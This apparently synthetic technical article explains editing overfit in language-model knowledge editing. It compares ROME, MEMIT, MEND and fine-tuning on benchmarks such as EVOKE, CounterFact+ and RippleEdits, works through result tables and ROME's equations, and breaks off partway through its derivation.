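# Editing overfit: when an edited language model gives the new answer to other questions about the same subject

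## Background: how a single fact is edited in a language model

Knowledge editing techniques change one fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts costs too much, so researchers look for a small change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) that replaces one fact and leaves the rest alone. A common side effect is editing overfit, in which the edited model also gives the new answer to other questions about the same subject that have a different answer.

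Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object o with a new object o*, called the edit target. The edit prompt is the sentence stem used to make the edit, here "Microsoft is founded by". *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a running example in which Steve Jobs replaces Bill Gates. The new fact is deliberately false because an unedited model gives a false answer a low probability. If that answer appears after the edit, the edit must have caused it.

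Four questions show what the edit ought to do and how it can go wrong.

| Question | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit | Overfitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | 1975 | Steve Jobs |
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Harvard | Reed College | Steve Jobs |
| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Jeff Bezos | Steve Jobs |

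The founding date and the founder of Amazon should stay the same. The college has to change because it depends on the edited fact. If Jobs founded Microsoft, the founder went to Reed. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. Their example is Lionel Messi, whose move to a new team may also change the country he lives in. An edited model can therefore get the college question wrong by keeping the old answer (Harvard) or by naming a person instead of a college, and only the second error is overfitting. Few models fail on every row of the table, and which rows they fail on depends a good deal on the editing method.

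### The parts of the model that matter

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28; both are open models used in much of this research. Each layer adds two contributions to a token's vector, one from attention and one from a feed-forward block. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, weighting some more heavily than others. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. One matrix turns the vector into an intermediate vector, the key, and a second matrix turns the key into an output, the value. The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector after the final layer.

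Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 statements. Then they restored the original vectors one at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. Unexpectedly, restoring a single vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered as much as 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that position (6.6 points at the peak, against 1.6 for attention), while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, and attention in the higher layers then carries them to the place where the model makes its prediction.

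### The editors

Plain fine-tuning (FT) trains the model by gradient descent on a sentence that states the new fact until the edit target becomes likely. It works on the edit prompt but often damages the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) limits the damage by capping how far any single weight may move.

MEND belongs to a second family of methods, which train an extra network to do the editing. MEND trains this network in advance on many example edits. The network then converts the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a more targeted change to the weights.

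Locate-then-edit methods start from the two-step picture of recall. They pick one or more feed-forward blocks and compute a key that represents the subject and a target vector that leads the model to predict o*. A formula then gives the change to the block's second matrix that makes the block return the target vector for that key. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, writes one fact into one layer this way. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), builds on ROME by spreading the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), and can insert thousands of facts at once. PMET refines the target vector by accounting for attention as well as the feed-forward block.

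A later method, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), estimates which keys the model already uses, typically from 100,000 triples drawn from Wikipedia, and projects the weight change onto the null space of those keys. This removes any part of the change that would alter the block's output for them. The guarantee directly covers only the keys in the sample, up to a numerical threshold.

Another way to edit a model is to state the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. On the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, this simple approach beat the weight editors they tried.

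### Passing the usual tests

Researchers normally judge an edit by three measures. Efficacy is whether the model now gives the new answer to the edit prompt. Paraphrase, or generalization, is whether it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded ("Who established Microsoft?"). Locality, which many papers call specificity, is whether the edit left other facts unchanged. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives the original names of the three measures as reliability, generalizability and locality.

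CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues released with ROME, tests an edit by comparing the probabilities of the new object o* and the old object o, given a subject s and a relation r. An edit passes on efficacy if P(o* | s, r) > P(o | s, r), and on paraphrase if the same holds for a reworded prompt. It passes on locality if P(o | s′, r) > P(o* | s′, r), where s′ is another subject that has the old object. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, the model should still give Paris a higher probability than New York as the location of the Louvre. The MEMIT paper describes the locality check the same way, with the example of asking what sport Kobe Bryant plays after an edit that has Michael Jordan play baseball.

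These tests exposed a weakness in earlier editors. On GPT-J, plain fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrase, but only 10.3% on locality, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model. The fine-tuned model gave the new answer to nearly every question. FT-L scored 78.6% on locality but only 47.9% on paraphrase. ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrase and 78.9% on locality, so it appeared to avoid the trade-off between them.

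The CounterFact scores don't cover other questions about the Eiffel Tower itself. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added such questions in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They edited GPT-J with 1,683 facts, one at a time, and tested it on prompts such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model passed if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit target.

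| Editor (GPT-J, % of prompts passed) | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Other subject, same relation | Same subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 17.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 11.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 17.4 |
| PMET | 99.4 | 92.7 | 81.5 | 27.7 |

The edits look nearly perfect in the first three columns, but the last column shows that the edited model has largely lost the ability to give any other answer about the subject. After a ROME edit, the average probability on the last column's prompts was 48.4% for the edit target and 3.3% for the true answer.

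Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a milder form of the same pattern in *Relation Also Knows*. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, ROME passed 48.5% of same-subject questions and PMET passed 55.6%. Part of the difference from the earlier results probably comes from how they chose the questions. They counted the unedited model's top-ranked answer as correct, so the model scored 100% before editing, and an answer it already favored should be harder to displace. MEND and FT-L passed 99.2% and 89.1% of the same-subject questions, but they passed only about half of the paraphrase tests, and an edit that barely takes hold has little effect on other questions.

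All of these percentages need caution because they compare only two candidate answers and ignore everything else the model might write. Pohl and colleagues scored four editors on CounterFact with GPT-J. MEMIT came first when they compared two candidates and last when the model had to rank each token of the right answer above all alternatives. A model can therefore pass the comparison without giving the correct answer. The models are also old and small. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-J has 6 billion, and the version used of Llama-2, another frequent choice, has 7 billion.

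### What counts as editing overfit

Zhang et al. (ICLR 2025) named and defined editing overfit. After an edit (s, r, o, o*), the model shows "a heightened likelihood of producing the edit target" in reply to questions that contain s or r, explicitly or implicitly, even when the correct answer is unrelated to o*.

That definition compares the edited model with the model before the edit, so a rise in the new answer's probability counts even if the top answer is still correct. The "or" covers two kinds of overfit, since the edited model may link the new answer to the subject or to the relation. A question about Microsoft's founding date tests for the first, and a question about Amazon's founder tests for the second. The requirement that the correct answer be unrelated to o* excludes cases where people could disagree about what the edited model should output.

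When Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field became medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine. They counted this as good generalization, which is defensible because a Curie who worked in medicine would have done medical work. Liu and colleagues changed Messi's native language to Chinese, and the ROME-edited model then completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with Shanghai Shenhua. This is clearly damage, because a footballer's native language doesn't determine his club. But the model did not output "Chinese", so the error falls outside the definition of editing overfit, and a score based only on the probability of the edit target could miss it.

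The word "overfit" can also mislead, because papers use it in two senses. In the ROME and MEMIT papers, an overfitted edit works on the exact edit prompt but fails on a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues use the word for an edit that makes the model give the new answer to too many questions. They attribute this to the same cause, which is that the model has learned one pairing of prompt and answer from very few examples. Wang and colleagues call much the same failure "specificity failure", and Liu and colleagues call it "over-generalizing".

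The names of the tests clash more badly, because two of them trade places from paper to paper.

| Source | Question about the edited subject, other relation | Question about the edited relation, other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | subject specificity | relation specificity |
| Cohen and colleagues | relation specificity | not among their criteria |
| Liu and colleagues | relation specificity | subject specificity |
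| Wang and colleagues | relation | neighborhood |

Both conventions are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues name a test after the part of the edit that the question repeats, while Cohen and colleagues use "relation specificity" to mean that an edit should affect its own relation and no other. Later papers still differ: the benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) follows Zhang and colleagues, while *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) keep the older usage of Cohen and colleagues. Comparing scores by name can therefore be badly misleading. *SUIT* (2025) reports a relation specificity of 22% for MEMIT, and Zhang and colleagues report 82% for the same editor on GPT-J. The scoring differs, but more importantly, the two figures measure different things.

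It is safer to name each prompt by what it shares with the edit. A same-subject prompt asks about a different relation of the edited subject ("When was Microsoft founded?"). A same-relation prompt asks about the edited relation for a different subject ("Who founded Amazon?"). A prefix-distraction prompt puts the edited fact before a question about another subject, as in "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?" The college question is a multi-hop prompt because the model must use the edited fact to reach an answer other than the edit target.

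## Benchmarks that expose the failure and what they find

The CounterFact test of Meng and colleagues largely misses editing overfit because its locality prompts never mention the edited subject. Later benchmarks include the subject in their questions. The most detailed of them, EVOKE, also measures the probability the model gives to the edit target.

### Stating the edited fact before another question

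Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". They call this the problem of "loud facts". CounterFact would catch neither error, because its prompts leave out the Louvre and it scores only "Paris" and "Rome".

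The CounterFact+ benchmark turns CounterFact's same-relation prompts into prefix-distraction prompts by putting the edited fact in front of each one. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The original prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French, and the model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

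| Editor (% of prompts passed) | GPT-2 XL, no prefix | GPT-2 XL, with prefix | GPT-J, no prefix | GPT-J, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

Some of the drop occurs even without editing. Unedited GPT-J loses 20 points when the prefix is added, probably because the prefix contains the wrong answer and language models tend to repeat recent words in their input. ROME loses 46 points, roughly 26 more than the unedited model. The same subtraction gives 22 points for MEMIT and 5 for FT-L. These differences are only a rough measure of the effect of editing, since the edit and the prefix may reinforce each other. Still, the prefix reverses the ranking of the editors, moving FT-L into first place ahead of MEMIT, which does best without it.

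Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used a measure that handles the prefix problem better, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the unedited model, P, and those of the edited model, P*, on the same prompt. This is the sum over all tokens w of P(w) log(P(w)/P*(w)), and it is zero if the edit changed nothing. Both models are given the same prefix, so its ordinary effect on the answer is present in both sets of probabilities. The measure also includes changes in the probability of words like "Vatican". On GPT-J, adding the prefix multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for FT-L. This is fairly direct evidence that the ROME and MEMIT edits cause much of the damage.

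The tests covered single edits to models of up to 6 billion parameters. Larger models did better both before and after editing, so we can't tell from this trend whether the problem would disappear with scale. The prompt prefix also contains the edited subject, the edited relation and the edit target together, which makes it hard to identify which of them causes the wrong answer.

### Asking about the subject's other properties

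Same-subject prompts separate these cues because they leave out the edited relation and the edit target. Cohen and colleagues use such prompts for one of the six tests of each edit in their benchmark, RippleEdits. They illustrate the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

Four of the tests check that the model's answers change where they depend on the new fact. The model must now name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and list Carminowe as a sibling when the question calls Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records" or uses his full name. The other two tests check that the remaining facts stay the same. Tyka Nelson must still be Prince's sister, and his mother must still be the same person. The question about his mother is the same-subject prompt.

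Such prompts need care because other properties of the subject may depend on the edited one. A person with a different mother may also have different siblings and aunts. Cohen and colleagues therefore listed by hand the relations that depend on each of 54 relations, and took same-subject questions only from outside the list for the edited relation. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database. Their table shows 2,000 edits based on recently added facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects, with an average of 3.7 to 7.8 same-subject questions per edit.

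The model writes up to 20 tokens and passes if the right answer appears among them, which is stricter than comparing two candidates. Cohen and colleagues kept only the edits that had worked and the questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the unedited model would score 100% on same-subject questions and any lower score is a loss. GPT-2 XL kept 37.6% of its correct answers after a ROME edit, 39.1% after MEMIT and 34.4% after MEND, averaged over the three groups of facts. The first LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, kept only 20.6% after ROME edits to popular subjects. It kept 78.0% when the new fact was in the prompt and the weights were unchanged.

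These scores show how often the model loses the right answer, but not what replaces it. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA by hand. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. An answer that repeated the edit target would fall in the last group, along with every other kind of wrong answer, and the sample covered all six tests. RippleEdits is therefore good evidence that edits damage a model's knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't show how much of the damage is overfitting.

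### How EVOKE tests an edit

Zhang and colleagues built EVOKE (Evaluation of Editing Overfit in Knowledge Editing) to track the edit target itself. It contains 1,489 edits and six tasks. Two recall tasks check that the edit worked, and four overfit tasks use questions whose right answer is unrelated to the edit target. In their example, an edit changes the origin of the British musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia.

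| Task | Example prompt | Right answer after the edit | Prompts in EVOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia | 1,489 |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia | 2,062 |
| Same subject | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician | 458 |
| Same relation | Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |
| Multi-hop | What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | cheesesteaks | 822 |
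| Prefix distraction | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |

Zhang and colleagues took much of their data from earlier benchmarks. The edits and recall prompts come from CounterFact and the popular-subject part of RippleEdits, the same-relation prompts from CounterFact, and the same-subject prompts from RippleEdits. For prefix distraction, they put the edited fact before the same-relation prompts, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had done.

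The multi-hop questions build on CounterFactPlus, a different dataset from CounterFact+. That dataset lacked the answers that were correct before each edit, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write them and checked that unedited GPT-J could recall them. They also had GPT-4o reword the questions, because some prompts hinted at the type of answer so strongly that an unedited model could guess the new one.

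The same-subject task matters most for editing overfit, but it has by far the fewest prompts, at 458. A score near 80% therefore has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, compared with less than 1 point for 10,310 prompts. That is precise enough to detect the large effects below, but not small differences between editors.

The prompt counts also suggest that the same-subject and same-relation tasks use different edits. The sample CounterFact entry that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues print has two paraphrases and ten same-relation prompts. If other entries have the same numbers, EVOKE's 2,062 paraphrases and 10,310 same-relation prompts both correspond to 1,031 edits. That leaves exactly 458 edits, which is also the number of same-subject prompts. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and the Spike Hughes example lists all six tasks under one edit, but the match is unlikely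 to be a coincidence.

If this is right, the gap between the two tasks may partly reflect which subjects the edits involve. Comparing each score with the unedited model's score on the same prompts is safer. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested GPT-J on both kinds of question with one set of edits, so different edits are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### The five scores, worked out on invented prompts

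Zhang and colleagues use five scores. Here "ans" is the correct answer after the edit, "ori" is the correct answer before the edit, and o* is the edit target.

- Direct probability: DP = P(o* | prompt), where lower is better.
- Correct answer probability: CAP = P(ans | prompt), where higher is better.
- Original answer probability: OAP = P(ori | prompt), where lower is better if the answer should have changed.
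- Editing overfit score: EOS = the share of prompts with P(ans | prompt) > P(o* | prompt), where higher is better.
- Answer modify score: AMS = the share of prompts with P(ans | prompt) > P(ori | prompt), where higher is better.

DP, CAP and OAP are averages over all the prompts in a task. The following example uses three multi-hop prompts about the edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The prompts and their probabilities are invented.

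| Invented prompt | Correct answer | Original answer | Edit target (Steve Jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College, 20% | Harvard, 10% | 40% |
| In which city was the founder of Microsoft born? | San Francisco, 30% | Seattle, 15% | 5% |
| What is the middle name of the founder of Microsoft? | Paul, 5% | Henry, 10% | 60% |

DP is (40 + 5 + 60)/3 = 35%, CAP is (20 + 30 + 5)/3 = 18.3%, and OAP is (10 + 15 + 10)/3 = 11.7%. The correct answer is more probable than the edit target only on the city question, so EOS is 1/3 = 33.3%. It is more probable than the original answer on the college and city questions, so AMS is 2/3 = 66.7%. This imaginary edit has mostly displaced the old answers, but "Steve Jobs" is now more probable than the correct answer on two of the three questions.

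Zhang and colleagues describe EOS in words as the share of cases in which the model favors the edit target over the correct answer. Their formula measures the opposite. On the invented prompts, the description would give 66.7%, while the formula gives 33.3%. Their tables follow the formula, marking higher EOS as better, and the unedited models have the high values. A reader who relied on the description would conclude that editing reduces overfitting.

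On the recall tasks, the correct answer is the edit target, so AMS is the same as CounterFact's efficacy and paraphrase scores. On the same-subject, same-relation and prefix-distraction tasks, the edit shouldn't change the answer, so "ans" and "ori" are the same and only DP, CAP and EOS are useful.

EOS is also more useful as a change from the unedited model's score than as a distance from 100, because unedited models don't reach 100. Unedited GPT-J scores 80.35 on same-subject prompts and 64.81 on prefix distraction. Even before editing, the model sometimes assigns the edit target a higher probability than the correct answer, either because it doesn't know the correct answer or because the prompt has just mentioned the edit target.

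A high EOS doesn't mean that the model answers correctly. Unedited GPT-J has the highest EOS on multi-hop prompts (94.16), yet it gives the correct post-edit answer an average probability of only 5.20%. Without the edit, the model is unlikely to answer that Microsoft's founder went to Reed, but it is even less likely to give a person's name when asked for a college.

### What the editors do to GPT-J and Llama-2-7B

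Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. All values in the table below are percentages, and the paraphrase column shows AMS. The table leaves out the editors combined with Learn the Inference, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Model and editor | Paraphrase | Same subject, DP | Same subject, EOS | Same relation, DP | Same relation, EOS | Multi-hop, EOS | Prefix distraction, EOS |
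|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.47 | 0.63 | 80.35 | 0.31 | 84.28 | 94.16 | 64.81 |
| GPT-J, FT | 97.73 | 37.5 (doubtful) | 61.5 (doubtful) | 56.46 | 9.74 | 25.55 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 45.44 | 0.93 | 77.07 | 1.40 | 80.24 | 85.77 | 56.30 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 54.17 | 12.09 | 33.84 | 13.33 | 53.09 | 84.43 | 29.40 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.27 | 54.15 | 6.77 | 2.51 | 79.64 | 34.91 | 32.57 |
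| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95.23 | 33.45 | 17.69 | 0.95 | 82.14 | 50.49 | 39.32 |
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 15.08 | 0.74 | 97.38 | 1.18 | 82.92 | 86.01 | 58.44 |
| Llama-2-7B, FT | 92.48 | 9.74 | 46.07 | 23.12 | 18.83 | 35.40 | 5.61 |
| Llama-2-7B, FT-L | 21.53 | 1.12 | 95.20 | 1.54 | 81.08 | 85.16 | 53.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 93.60 | 21.82 | 45.63 | 2.09 | 81.11 | 63.99 | 46.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 96.80 | 39.09 | 23.36 | 3.87 | 78.08 | 48.18 | 25.36 |

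ROME mainly harms answers to questions about the edited subject. On GPT-J, it raises the average probability of the edit target on same-subject prompts from 0.63% to 54.15%. EOS falls from 80.35 to 6.77, so the right answer is more probable than the edit target on 31 of the 458 prompts, compared with 368 before editing. On same-relation prompts, EOS falls only from 84.28 to 79.64. In the running example, the edited model would often give "Steve Jobs" as the year of Microsoft's founding but would still usually rank Jeff Bezos above Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon.

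MEMIT follows the same pattern on both models. It overfits less than ROME on GPT-J but considerably more on Llama-2-7B, so neither editor is reliably safer. Before editing, Llama-2-7B did much better than GPT-J, with a same-subject EOS of 97.38 and an average probability of 42.37% for the right answer. After MEMIT edits, that probability was 8.93%, so the problem is not confined to facts the model barely knew.

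#### Fine-tuning and MEND

Plain fine-tuning and MEND overfit to the relation as well as to the subject. Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B falls from 97.38 to 46.07 on same-subject prompts and from 82.92 to 18.83 on same-relation prompts. On GPT-J, MEND cuts the two scores to 33.84 and 53.09. A model edited this way is likely to say that Steve Jobs founded Amazon too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and MEND tie the whole prompt to the new answer, whereas ROME and MEMIT work on the representation of the subject.

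The fine-tuning figures for GPT-J look wrong. The preprint and the conference version of the paper both give a DP of 37.5%, a CAP of 0.38% and an EOS of 61.5 on same-subject prompts. An EOS of 61.5 means that the right answer was more probable than the edit target on 61.5% of prompts. Since the right answer's probability averaged only 0.38%, the edit target must have had almost no probability on those prompts. To average 37.5% overall, it would need to average at least 96% on the rest, which is possible but hard to believe.

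The number of prompts also suggests that 61.5 may be an error. Every other same-subject EOS in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 458, but 61.5 falls between 281 prompts (61.4%) and 282 (61.6%). Since 37.5% written as a fraction rounds to 0.38, someone may have entered one result twice. The claim that fine-tuning overfits to the subject is better supported by the results on Llama-2-7B and on GPT-2 XL, where the same-subject EOS fell from 85.59 to 51.31.

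#### Edits that only half work

FT-L's edits have little effect beyond the exact sentence it trained on, so they also do little to other questions about the subject. On GPT-J, its efficacy on the training sentence is 99.81%, and its same-subject EOS is 77.07, close to the unedited model's 80.35. But its paraphrase score is only 45.44, so when someone rewords the edit prompt, the model still prefers the old answer more often than not. On Llama-2-7B, the paraphrase score is 21.53, against 15.08 for the unedited model. An editor that did nothing would get the best overfitting scores in the table, so those scores mean little unless the paraphrase score is also high.

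MEND's edits to GPT-J also fail on nearly half of the rewordings, for a paraphrase score of 54.17, but they still leak into questions about other relations. This result conflicts with the 99.2% that MEND scored on same-subject questions in the test by Liu and colleagues. Their questions had answers that GPT-J already favored, whereas EVOKE uses answers from Wikidata to which GPT-J gave an average probability of only 6.95% before editing. That probably explains some of the difference, but the gap seems too large for this to be the only cause.

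#### Multi-hop questions

The multi-hop results are better than the EOS column suggests. On GPT-J, ROME raises the probability of the edit target from 0.27% to 41.03%, but it also raises the probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96% and lowers that of the original answer from 12.61% to 3.65%. AMS rises from 30.66 to 80.92, much as in the invented example, where the old answers become less likely but the edit target is the most likely. The edit therefore does affect answers to questions that depend on the new fact, but the model often stops at the intermediate step and gives the founder's name instead of his college.

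In one example, Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun in Portugal, then asked for the capital of the country where the town lies. The correct answer after the edit is Lisbon, but the fine-tuned version wrote "Portugal" over and over. The FT-L and MEND versions gave neither "Portugal" nor "Lisbon", which again suggests that their better overfitting scores come from weak edits.

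#### Prefix distraction

Every editor lowers the prefix-distraction score, but by widely varying amounts. The GPT-J results closely match those of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (32.57 against 33 for ROME, 39.32 against 40 for MEMIT, and 56.30 against 54 for FT-L). This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, though both groups took their prompts from CounterFact and their editing code from Meng and colleagues.

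EVOKE's prefix-distraction prompts are its same-relation prompts with the edited fact in front, so comparing the two shows the effect of the prefix. The prefix lowers EOS by about 19 points for unedited GPT-J and by 47 points, from 79.64 to 32.57, for ROME-edited GPT-J. Without the prefix, the edited model handles questions about other subjects almost as well as it did before the edit. Same-relation scores can therefore make an edit look more contained than it would be in a longer passage that mentions the edited subject.

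### A score that rewards overfitting

Overfitting can also raise a model's score if the benchmark doesn't penalize wrong extra answers. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 11,924 questions that involve lists, such as which schools two people both attended. With one edit at a time on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, MEMIT reached 22.43% accuracy. MeLLo, which stores the new facts outside the model and looks them up, reached only 3.83%. This surprised Cheng and colleagues because earlier studies had generally found that lookup methods handle complex questions better.

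One test question was which educational institutions Ted Schroeder and Laurene Powell Jobs both attended. The edit gives Schroeder two schools, the Wharton School and the University of Cambridge. The schools listed for Powell Jobs are the University of Pennsylvania, Stanford and the Wharton School. Only Wharton is on both lists, but the edited model answered "The Wharton School, University of Cambridge". It repeated the injected list without comparing it with Powell Jobs's.

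This answer got full marks for new knowledge. Half of the accuracy figure is the share of newly correct answers that appear in the model's output. The model named Wharton, the only newly correct answer here, so it scored 1 out of 1, and the wrong answer, Cambridge, did not lower the score. The more often a model repeats the injected fact, the more of these points it gets. EVOKE avoids this because the edit target is never a correct answer in its overfit tasks.

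Cheng and colleagues attribute MEMIT's high accuracy largely to this kind of repetition, but one example can't establish how large the effect is. MEMIT also beat MeLLo on the other half of the score, which measures how many previously correct answers the model keeps (23.86% against 2.25%). Cheng and colleagues separately attribute MeLLo's poor result to a small model's trouble following its multi-step instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B the gap was much narrower, at 28.56% for MEMIT and 15.58% for MeLLo. The Schroeder case is best read as an example of overfitting in a newer model and a warning about how to score it.

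### Measurements on newer models

Most of the figures so far come from models released between 2019 and 2023. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic comparison with MEMIT on more recent Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It reports the share of prompts on which the edit target beats the correct answer, so here a lower figure is better.

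| Model after MEMIT edits | Same-subject prompts won by the edit target | Same-relation prompts won by the edit target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72.93% | 18.28% |
| Mistral | 70.31% | 21.15% |
| Qwen | 75.33% | 18.60% |

Subtracting these figures from 100 gives an EOS of about 25 to 30 on same-subject prompts and 79 to 82 on same-relation prompts. MEMIT's scores on Llama-2-7B were 23.36 and 78.08, so the newer models overfit almost as much. The table has no figures for unedited models, but GPT-J and Llama-2-7B prefer the edit target on 16% to 17% of same-relation prompts before any edit, so most of the right-hand column is probably not the result of editing. Some of the same researchers worked on EVOKE, so this is not an independent replication.

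*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested editors on Olmo-3-7B after a long sequence of edits and reported efficacy, generalization and a single specificity score on EVOKE. MEMIT scored 64.80, 63.81 and 51.16 respectively. Readers can't tell from the single specificity score how the model did on same-subject questions, and MEMIT's low efficacy means many of the edits had failed anyway.

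ROME-edited GPT-J gets only 31 of EVOKE's 458 same-subject comparisons right. Pooling these prompts with EVOKE's 10,310 same-relation prompts would make this failure look like a modest side effect, because the edited model would score 76.5, compared with 84.1 for the unedited model.

Ye and colleagues also question whether these benchmarks reflect how people use edited models. The usual tests give the model an unfinished sentence and check the probability of the next words, so the model has to answer a multi-hop question straight away. When Ye and colleagues asked edited versions of recent models complex questions in an ordinary chat format, many of the answers used the new fact correctly, even with older editing methods. They argue that a chat model can combine the edited fact with its other knowledge, and that sentence-completion tests suppress this ability.

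This is a good reason to be especially careful with the multi-hop scores. A model that generates "The founder of Microsoft is Steve Jobs" can then generate that he attended Reed College, so the edit target helps it reach the answer. The edit target doesn't help with a question about the year Microsoft was founded, and better reasoning would help only if it led the model to rule out a person's name as a date. Good multi-hop answers in chat therefore don't show that same-subject errors are gone.

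## How an edit ties the new answer to the subject alone

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT overfit to the subject because both methods work on the model's representation of it. ROME's published equations support this and show where the relation drops out of the edit. This argument is based on how the method works, not on tests of edited models.

### The key stands for the subject

ROME edits W, the second matrix of one feed-forward block (the one in layer 18 for GPT-2 XL). After the edit, W maps the subject's key k*, here the key for Microsoft, to the target vector v*.

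To find the key, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and reads the key at the name's last token. The words before the name affect this key, so ROME takes an average:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s), where k(x) = σ(W_fc γ(a + h))

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N random texts generated by the model, and xⱼ + s is that text followed by the subject. The other symbols describe the block at the subject's last token. The vector h comes from the previous layer, a is what attention adds to it, γ normalizes the sum, W_fc is the block's first matrix, and σ is a nonlinear function.

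The body of Meng and colleagues' paper describes 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, while the appendix describes 20 texts of 5 or 10 tokens. Removing the texts lowered ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, but using longer texts or more of them made almost no difference. That score combines efficacy, paraphrase and locality, so it couldn't have shown harm to other facts about the subject.

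Every text used for the key stops at "Microsoft". The words "is founded by" play no part in it.

### The target vector carries the new answer

ROME then searches for v* without changing any weights. It replaces the block's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, runs the later layers as usual, and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

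P_z is the model's prediction with z in place, and P is its ordinary prediction. The edit prompt p is "Microsoft is founded by", and the new answer o* is "Steve Jobs". The first term falls as o* becomes more likely after p, which again follows the random texts xⱼ. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes changes to the model's prediction after the prompt p′, "Microsoft is a".

The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. At that point, "Steve Jobs" has a probability of about 95% or more after the edit prompt. The resulting vector is v*.

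The relation enters the edit through the edit prompt, but it affects only which vector ROME stores. The edited model still retrieves that vector using the key, which depends on the subject and whatever text came before it.

### The update writes the pair into the matrix

The last step is a formula for the edited matrix:

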